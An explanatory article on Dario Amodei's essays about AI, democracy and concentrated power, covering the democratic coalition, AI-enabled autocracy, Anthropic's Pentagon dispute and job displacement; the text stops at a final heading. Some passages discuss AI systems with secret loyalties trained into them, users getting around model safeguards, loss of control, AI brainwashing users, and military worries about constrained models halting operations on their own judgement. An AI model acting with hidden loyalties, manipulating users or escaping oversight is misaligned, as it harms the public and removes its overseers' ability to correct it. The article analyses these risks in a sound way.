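# Dario Amodei's essays on whether AI will weaken democracy and concentrate economic power

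## The 2024 essay's hopes for democracy and for poor countries

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. According to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024), he holds a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and was vice president of research at OpenAI before he and his sister Daniela left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It sells access to its models while warning that such models could do great harm.

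Since 2024 Amodei has written five essays that discuss what advanced AI could do to democracy and to the spread of wealth. He worries that AI could end the need rulers and owners have always had for other people to carry out their orders and do the work. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes how the world might look if everything went well, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) goes through the dangers. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) makes proposals for legislation and foreign policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) call for slower development of the most capable models.

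### What Amodei means by powerful AI

The forecasts all concern one kind of system. Amodei calls it powerful AI, because he finds the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), imprecise and loaded with science fiction. Amodei gives it six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
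- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them on its own, asking for clarification where necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

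His shorthand for all this is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the list unchanged in January 2026.

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has slipped from 2026 to about 2027, while his confidence has risen. In October 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2026 he saw a decent chance of it within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. By June he thought it likely if the scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power, held for another year or two. The hopes in the 2024 essay concern the five to ten years after such a system exists, whenever that is.

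### Growth in poor countries

Output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. If AI made rich countries richer and did little for the others, Amodei would call it a "terrible moral failure". He hopes instead for growth of 20% a year across the developing world, which he calls a dream scenario, not the default.

Half of the 20% annual growth Amodei hopes for in poor countries would come from better economic decisions. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and Amodei credits planners who used a few policies, such as promoting exports and avoiding reliance on natural resources. AI systems advising finance ministries and central banks might do as well as those planners. The other 10 points would come from new technology spreading by itself, as mobile phones spread through Africa without philanthropy,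 and from the extra productivity of people who no longer have malaria or AIDS.

At 20% annual growth, Amodei writes, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per head in five to ten years, and much of the rest of the developing world would pass the present American level. Growth at that rate multiplies income by about 2.5 in five years and by 6.2 in ten, so $2,000 a head becomes roughly $5,000 and then $12,400. China's figure was around $13,000 in 2024, so sub-Saharan Africa would need about the full ten years to reach it, and longer once population growth is counted. To pass the American level of $75,000 within ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000 a head, far more than India or Indonesia has now.

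Amodei is less sure of any of this than he is of progress in biology. He judges a field by how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays fixed. He thinks it helps enormously in biology, because perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress, and a tiny number of researchers make those discoveries, often years after they first became possible. He thinks it helps less in an economy, where laws, habits and interests limit its effect. He doubts that even powerful AI could centrally plan something so complex, and he doesn't think governments should hand over economic policy to such a system in any case.

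Corruption deepens poverty, and poverty leads to more corruption. Weak ministries would still have to carry out even an excellent growth plan, and a government may not want the plan at all. Amodei accepts that countries must decide for themselves. These obstacles are probably why he is most hopeful about health. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Health workers eradicated smallpox through top-down campaigns, and a vaccine needed only once requires much less from a local health system than repeated treatment does.

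Individuals may also refuse the technology, which Amodei calls the opt-out problem. He fears a loop in which the people least able to make good decisions reject the technology that would improve their decisions, until they form an underclass. He rules out coercion, but expects the problem to fade because people mostly adopt new technology when the choice is their own. In his view, collective political decisions have held back technologies like nuclear power. This reasoning is more reassuring about medicines than about economic growth, because letting AI shape a country's economic policy is a collective decision.

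Automation may also prevent poor countries from developing the way East Asia did. Amodei gives this obstacle a couple of sentences, but it looks like the hardest of all to countries hoping to follow that example.

Countries that hope to copy East Asia's growth would start by exporting factory goods made with cheap labour, as East Asia did. If machines can make those goods anywhere, that precedent is weaker than it looks, and Amodei relies on it for half of the 20% annual economic growth he hopes poor countries can reach. He leaves the problem to economists and policymakers.

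### Why democracy has to be fought for

Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy and peace. AI can strengthen either side in a conflict, and autocrats in particular want better propaganda and surveillance. He also recalls earlier optimism that failed. Francis Fukuyama wrote of a final triumph of liberal democracy, American policymakers thought trade would liberalise China, and many people expected the internet to undermine dictators. Amodei concludes that anyone who wants AI to favour democracy will have to fight for it, and that victory is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

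His plan for the fight is a coalition of democracies, which in 2024 he called an "entente", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. It works in four steps:

1. The democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. They secure their own supply chain, scale up their models quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
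2. They use the lead to achieve military superiority, which is the stick.
3. They offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for support for their strategy of promoting democracy. This is the carrot, and Amodei compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology.
4. As others join, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by taking the same bargain: they give up competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

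The hoped-for result is an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

Amodei thinks AI might favour democracy everywhere, but only under that condition. He gives two reasons. Healthier, better educated people tend to support authoritarian leaders less, and free information undermines regimes that survive by keeping people from learning how many others share their discontent. He imagines everyone carrying an AI that dictators cannot block, with the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. The first reason, which relies on prosperity, is weaker because China, his own example, grew rich without liberalising. The second holds only if democracies stay far enough ahead that censors cannot catch up.

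### Courts, services and deliberation

Amodei also wants AI to improve democracies themselves. Judges are uneven in how they apply vague legal standards, such as the American ban on "cruel and unusual punishment", and ordinary software cannot handle such standards. He argues that AI is the first technology that can make broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way. He would have AI assist judges, not replace them, while researchers study its training and look inside the model for hidden bias. Similar systems could monitor courts and police for rights violations. Because a biased model would repeat its bias in every case, fairness depends heavily on the researchers' checks.

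Amodei pictures an AI that helps each person get all the public services the law entitles them to, such as health benefits and social security, and comply with confusing rules. He thinks bad services are a major source of cynicism about government. He also suggests that AI could gather citizens' opinions and look for common ground between them, which Anthropic has tried with the Computational Democracy Project. He calls these ideas somewhat vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian", and offers no trial results.

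### The coalition in 2026

By January 2026 Amodei's case for the coalition had become more urgent and more military. He wrote that the United States and its allies should sell no chips, chipmaking tools or datacentres to the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. He also explained how a temporary lead could last, which the 2024 plan had not done. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead.

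In June Amodei set out what membership in the coalition would involve. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence, and coordinate safety rules, medical approvals and help for displaced workers. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression through surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons, and adopt safeguards against it at home. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit less similar countries that met its standards.

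The condition for joining the coalition has changed since 2024, from supporting the promotion of democracy to renouncing certain uses of AI. The new condition is more precise, but it might admit a state that holds no free elections. Enforcement is weak because every member keeps full authority over its own affairs, which leaves expulsion as the obvious penalty. Even after being expelled, a government that had already filled its datacentres with the coalition's chips could use them against its own people. Amodei had raised a similar worry in January about undemocratic countries that host large datacentres.

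The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the June proposal as Cold War logic and mentioned that Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market listing that month. Limits on Chinese developers would also benefit Anthropic commercially, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

In September Amodei added a proposal missing from the earlier versions, to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments on safety as far as anyone can verify that they comply. He did not relax his position on export controls, and asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and remote use of datacentres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility. Some cooperation was still possible, and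 in November Amodei applauded the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would require far less of either side than verified limits on development.

### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks the plan defeats itself. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) objects to the words "scaling quickly", arguing that if the West races, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so the winner, unlike in an arms race, would be no better off than the loser.

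The argument depends on that last expectation. Tegmark argued that companies mostly trained models not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things. He added that research on controlling systems with added memory and tools was primitive, and that the leading companies spent far less on control than on capability. These are good reasons to think the problem was unsolved in 2024, but they don't establish that it would stay unsolved.

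His alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and developers could not build AGI until they could offer numerical guarantees. The United States and China could then press all other countries to follow. But because the definition includes control, regulators would need a reliable test for it before they could decide which systems to permit.

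When Jordan Schneider asked Amodei on ChinaTalk in February 2025 how export controls fitted with his fear of racing, Amodei said the two weren't really opposed and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. This implies that a clear leader has room to be careful. In January 2026 he accepted that AI models are unpredictable and hard to control, but denied that theory alone makes disaster inevitable or even probable. In November he argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology. He rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

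The two men disagree mainly about how likely loss of control is. An American lead helps little if loss of control is likely whoever builds powerful AI, but if careful builders can avoid it, who leads matters a great deal and permanent autocracy becomes the larger fear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that the American government will still control AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the export controls but objects to the adversarial framing and to what he sees as a commitment to racing.

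Amodei has moved closer to Tegmark's position on speed. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale quickly, but since September 2026 he has wanted the leading companies to slow down. This strains his plan, because he now wants to limit AI building better AI, the process that could make a democratic lead permanent. The plan therefore has to rely more on export controls. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks that even this slowdown concedes too much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and proposes a treaty to halt the race. It acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead and that inspections could leak secrets, but argues that racing is more dangerous than either.

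## How AI could let a few people rule without many helpers

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to lead in AI partly because he fears autocracies that nobody could overthrow. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. In an AI-enabled autocracy, one person or a small group could use AI to watch, persuade and coerce a population without relying on those people, so their limits would no longer constrain the ruler.

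Amodei gives no historical cases of people refusing orders, but refusal has sometimes worked and sometimes failed. It works when too many people refuse for a ruler to replace them all. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the government replaced him and other commanders obeyed.

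The argument assumes that the AI obeys. Amodei treats loss of control as a separate danger, and here he asks what happens if someone powerful controls the "country of geniuses". He says current models are unpredictable, and a ruler who replaced soldiers with an AI that unpredictable would take a large risk. The ruler would also need people to make chips, build drones and run datacentres, at least until machines did that work too, and those people could refuse while the system was being built. But they would have to know what they were building, and in June Amodei warned that a seizure of power could happen very quickly or in secret.

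### The four tools

Amodei lists four uses of AI that worry him most. Each could take over work for which repressive governments have needed people.

- Fully autonomous weapons could do the work of soldiers and police. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, with powerful AI on board and a stronger system coordinating them across the world. They could defeat any army and follow every citizen around.
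- AI surveillance could do the work of informers. A powerful system could probably break into any computer, read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.
- AI propaganda could do the work of party officials and broadcasters. A personal AI agent that knew someone for years could gradually shape all of that person's opinions.
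- AI strategic advice could do the work of generals and diplomats. He calls this a "virtual Bismarck", which would improve the other three tools and invent new ones.

The evidence is strongest for surveillance, because the Chinese government already uses AI to repress the Uyghurs. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, although they are not yet fully autonomous. The case for propaganda is weaker, though a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones might not need propaganda. Amodei suggests that better models could brainwash most of a population into any ideology. He points to "AI psychosis", in which chatbot users develop delusions, and to people who form relationships with "AI girlfriends". These cases show only that AI can strongly influence some people.

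### Whom Amodei fears most

Amodei ranks possible abusers of AI by their access to it, their existing political power and their record of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there, and that the Chinese people would suffer most from it.

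Amodei's second concern is democracies that are competitive in AI. He wants them to have powerful military AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. But the safeguards that stop a democracy from turning its army and intelligence services on its own people could fail if a few people can operate the AI tools. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body and sometimes attacks it. His third concern is undemocratic countries with large datacentres. He ranks them lower because, although they could seize the machines, most can't develop frontier models.

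Amodei's list ends with AI companies, and he admits that including them is awkward because he runs one. They have the models, the datacentres and the expertise, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users whom they could try to brainwash. They lack a state's infrastructure and legitimacy, so much of what a company would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal, or at least very suspicious.

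The order depends heavily on how much weight each criterion gets. The companies would rank near the top if access to AI were the only criterion, because governments have to buy the best models from them. China is the clearest case of AI-assisted repression, but replacing officials and soldiers with AI could change more in a democracy, where they can still refuse orders without risking their lives.

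### Nuclear deterrence and countermeasures

One objection is that nuclear weapons would deter anyone from conquering other countries with AI. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He offers no technical evidence that any of this is feasible, and he concedes that it may not be. His stronger reply is that a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never produce a clear moment at which a nuclear response made sense. Deterrence also doesn't protect people from repression by their own government, which is the danger he started from.

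Another objection is that people will develop countermeasures, such as drones to fight drones, better cyberdefence and ways to resist propaganda. Amodei answers that these will work only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI. He worries that whoever leads in AI could keep pulling ahead, preventing a balance of power. Even if states did balance one another, the world could divide into autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government repressing a population that has no powerful AI of its own.

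This reply is stronger than the one about nuclear weapons because its last step doesn't depend on any country winning the race. But that step does require governments to have much better AI than their citizens, which seems likely in a state that controls its datacentres and less likely where companies sell similar models to everyone. Some defences may also be cheaper than the attacks they stop. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei hopes that cyberdefence can keep up with AI attacks if people invest in it.

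### Limits on democratic governments

Amodei would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI are harder cases, because democracies may need both to defend themselves, so he would allow them with great caution and strong safeguards. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons directly.

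Amodei uses public conversations to show why existing law may not be enough. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the American government, but it would probably not stop the government from recording every conversation on street corners. Until recently, such recordings would have been nearly useless because listening to them all would have taken too much human work, and this protected people. AI could transcribe and interpret every conversation, then combine them into a picture of how loyal each citizen is.

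Courts may adapt better than this example suggests. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for long-term records of where a phone has been, partly because following someone for that long used to be impractical. Judges could extend that reasoning to recorded conversations, though a case takes years and the government would have the recordings in the meantime. Amodei prefers new civil-liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment. He also wants an international taboo against using AI for repression, and would treat some large-scale uses as crimes against humanity.

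In June Amodei made four more specific proposals:

1. Autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, should answer to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal panel or the courts could hold an off switch, developers could train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight, or both.
2. The United States should ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police.
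3. Congress should close the data-broker loophole, which lets the government buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.
4. Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory case, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that case.

The first proposal tries most directly to restore the check that human soldiers provided, since a court could stop a weapon from carrying out an unlawful order. It works only if the executive can't disable the switch or retrain the system. Closing the data-broker loophole would help with purchased data but not with the street-corner recordings, which the government would make itself. The right to AI advice would help a defendant in court more than someone who doesn't know that a secret system has marked them as disloyal, and it would be hard to enforce if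 the government's models were classified. None of the four proposals deals with mass propaganda, although Amodei had called it a bright red line in January.

### Training an AI to refuse

Anthropic has also tried to train its AI to refuse to help with a power grab. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and which sets out the values and character it wants its general-access models to have. Amodei describes the constitution as mostly principles, with a few absolute prohibitions. One forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

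The constitution argues, as Amodei's essay does, that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, so Claude should see itself as one of those many hands and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person acts openly. The absolute prohibition covers only flagrant cases, and Claude must use its judgement in the rest.

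If the training works, every copy of the model refuses to help a would-be dictator, who then can't look for the minority willing to obey, as the Chinese government did after General Xu refused. But if someone finds a way around the training, every copy may help, because the copies all make nearly the same decision, unlike soldiers, who decide separately. Amodei accepts that users can get around any model's safeguards. A plotter could also divide the work into tasks that look harmless, and whoever controls the training could remove the refusal. Because Anthropic controls the training of its own models, the promise that they will refuse Anthropic is the hardest one for outsiders to rely on.

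Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examined the same danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They also start from the point that AI could replace the people a coup has needed, but they focus on heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, including those in democracies. They worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties trained into them, and a small group having exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. A published constitution addresses open loyalty, but it can't rule out secret loyalties and does nothing about exclusive access. They recommend audits for secret loyalties and, to prevent exclusive access, sharing capabilities among several parties who can check one another.

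A single company's refusal also leaves other suppliers free to agree. The American military gave this problem a practical test in 2026.

### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

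Amodei's reasons overlapped only partly with those in his essay. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a narrower objection than the fear that too few people would control such weapons. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about the street-corner recordings, "all lawful uses" would include them, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent them.

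On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces.

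The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws. One defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found it undisputed that the company can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, or read the military's prompts. The two restrictions existed only in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

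On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and misused the law on supply chain risks. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened in the same meeting to treat the company as essential and as a danger, and that a Pentagon official had written the day after the designation that "we are very close here" about a contract. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

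The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, took a view closer to Thayer's. In April it refused to suspend the designation. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier could justify the designation. Those two judges formed the majority when the court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining military operations.

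Unpredictability is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concern about constrained models is more serious, and it creates a problem for the constitution. A commander who needs a weapon to work has good reason to worry about an AI that may judge an order illegitimate and stop, but an AI that always obeys removes the check Amodei wants to preserve. His June proposal to give courts and legislators a say over the weapon is easier to defend on democratic grounds than relying on a supplier's private judgement.

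On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the designation under the second law stands, whatever happens to Lin's ruling.

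The Pentagon didn't wait for the courts to rule before looking for other suppliers. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Anthropic's, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) expected the rest to follow within weeks. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Anthropic, like General Xu, refused, and the government found a replacement.

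Some people at those other suppliers did object. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to do the work. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again or accept the two restrictions from anyone else, and only a law could impose them on every supplier.

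## Democracy and wealth when human labour is no longer needed

A government that replaced its soldiers and officials with AI would still need people to run the economy and pay taxes. Amodei thinks AI could end that need too, without anyone using force. Companies would find AI cheaper than employees, and citizens would lose the influence that comes from others depending on their work.

### Why Amodei expects AI to displace workers

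In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In an Axios interview that May, quoted in the blog post *UBI* (2025), he told AI companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" the coming job losses. He also suggested a "token tax" on AI companies, including his own.

Earlier machines didn't cause lasting unemployment, and in January 2026 Amodei explained why with the example of farming. When machines did 90% of a farmer's job, the farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so each worker produced more and earned more. Later machines did nearly everything and farm employment collapsed, but people moved to factories and then to offices. He would bet "pretty strongly" against a repeat, for four reasons:

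- AI is improving faster than people can learn new jobs. In two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers.
- AI covers most kinds of thinking at once. Someone who loses a junior job in finance could normally try consulting or law, but AI may take those jobs too, along with any new ones that appear.
- AI seems to advance from less able workers to more able ones. People can retrain when a machine takes over a skill, but they can't easily change their general ability, so some could form an unemployed or badly paid underclass.
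- Developers quickly fix what AI does badly. Farmers benefited from the tasks machines couldn't do, but AI companies look for such gaps and train the next model on them.

Amodei accepts that the speed of change would make the transition painful but wouldn't by itself make displacement permanent. His case for lasting displacement depends mostly on the breadth of AI and on developers closing the gaps in its abilities, since together these could leave people with no other work to move into. His claim about workers' ability is the most speculative, because he bases it largely on coding, and people of every level of ability work in trades that AI has hardly touched.

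Amodei also answers several arguments that people will keep their jobs. He agrees that many companies will adopt AI slowly, which is why his forecast allows up to five years, but he expects startups to help them adopt it or to replace them. He thinks physical work offers only a little more time, because AI will speed up the development of robots. He is less certain about work that benefits from a human touch, but says his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors.

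Deloitte's *AI and the end of work*, an economist's reply to Amodei, gives much more weight to human contact. Doctors, lawyers and waiters also judge moods, persuade and encourage, and people may prefer a person even when a machine is technically better. Amodei himself has noted that radiologists still have jobs although AI reads scans very well, partly because they explain the results to patients. The economist adds that technology lowers prices and so raises demand, and that cheaper computing created new industries in this way.

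Jobs such as radiology can survive while some of their tasks still need a person, but Amodei expects developers to automate those tasks too. Cheaper products create jobs only if people still do part of the work. The desire for human company is a better objection to his argument, because a more capable machine still isn't a person, but nobody knows whether that desire could provide work for almost everyone.

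The remaining reason is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system is 1,000 times as productive as a person at research and 100 times as productive at bookkeeping. While AI time is scarce, the system should do research and leave the bookkeeping to people. Amodei replies that when the gaps are this large, even tiny costs of dealing with people could make the trade not worthwhile, and that wages could be very low even if people were still hired. Much also depends on whether computing power stays scarce, because if companies can add it cheaply, they will run AI for both jobs, and no bookkeeper can charge more than the AI costs.

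### What the 2026 job figures show

Amodei's forecast has until 2030 to come true. In January 2026 he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

The latest American evidence comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The two groups' November report, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that employers had never hired the missing white-collar workers, rather than laying them off. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reported that Anthropic is one of RAISE US's main corporate partners.

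The size of the gap depends heavily on which years are used to calculate the trend. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, used growth from 2015 to 2019 and found a gap twice as large. The 2005–19 trend is lower because it includes the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

Neither trend line shows what caused the decline. The November report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible explanations. The timing supports these explanations, since Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates the start of the decline to late 2022 and, by Amodei's account, models could still barely complete a line of code more than a year later. Something other than AI must have started the decline, although AI may be prolonging it.

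Job advertisements are better evidence of an effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the wider economy hardly changed. But some of those industries hired unusually fast during the pandemic, which raises the average.

Wages may be changing before employment does. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on the number of jobs. Service workers and the lowest earners lost the most, while the effect on top earners was not significant. These results fit Amodei's fear of a badly paid underclass better than his forecast about office jobs, but the data end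 before the much stronger models of 2026.

Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, doesn't see mass displacement yet either. At a Harvard discussion in September, when American unemployment was 4.1%, he said Anthropic's data looked more consistent with a technology that makes skilled workers more productive, according to Zhao's Chinese-language report (2026). But the unemployment rate can fail to reflect the problem Amodei describes, because a graduate who wanted an office job but works in a café counts as employed.

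In the same month, Anthropic published three scenarios for the American job market. The headline figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) is the loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years. By the Burning Glass count, that would be more than six million jobs, about four times the present gap.

### From losing work to losing influence

Amodei's larger worry is political. He gives it only a few sentences because others had already written about it, but the argument has four steps:

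1. Democracy is secure partly because the economy can't run without the population.
2. AI may end the economy's need for the population.
3. Nothing else would give ordinary citizens enough influence to make up for this loss.
4. The "implicit social contract of democracy" may therefore stop working.

Amodei states every premise of his argument except one, that nothing besides economic leverage would protect citizens' influence. His conclusion depends on this premise because people also have votes, courts, property and the ability to protest. He also doesn't explain how economic leverage works. Presumably workers can strike, governments need the taxes workers pay, and both governments and employers gain from a healthy and educated workforce.

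Pensioners show that a large minority can keep its influence without working, but it is much less clear that a whole population could. Pensioners have mostly stopped working, yet they keep their rights, and in many democracies politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. But they live among workers who have parents, expect to grow old and depend on the same courts and elections.

Oil states come closer to that case, because their governments can collect much of their revenue without taxing citizens' work. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have shared some of their oil wealth with citizens through public jobs and services, but have given them little say in government. Wealth that doesn't depend on citizens' work therefore needn't destroy a democracy that already has strong institutions, and it can help an autocracy survive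 without sharing power. Norway is only a partial test, since most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

The Gulf states also show that being needed isn't enough to give people political power. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar but have almost no political influence, because they can't vote and the government can deport them. Work gives people power only if they can organise and refuse to do it. Amodei could accept this, since he calls the need for the population a backstop and not the whole basis of democracy. But it makes laws and institutions more important than the short version of his argument suggests.

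*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Governments and companies that earn their income from AI would have less reason to invest in people, just as rulers with oil revenue often neglect education and industry. Amodei's argument leaves out this motive, which doesn't require anyone to want to harm citizens. A forerunner to that work, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, warns that society could become static, with today's inequalities of power made permanent, even if governments paid everyone a generous income from AI wealth.

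In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part in them. As AI replaces people in these roles, each could become less responsive to what people want and make the others less responsive too. Amodei fears that a small group will control everyone else, but Kulveit and colleagues think even that group could lose control, because owners who ignored AI's recommendations would fall behind those who followed them. If they are right, taxing the rich would solve only part of the problem.

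### How much wealth a few people could hold

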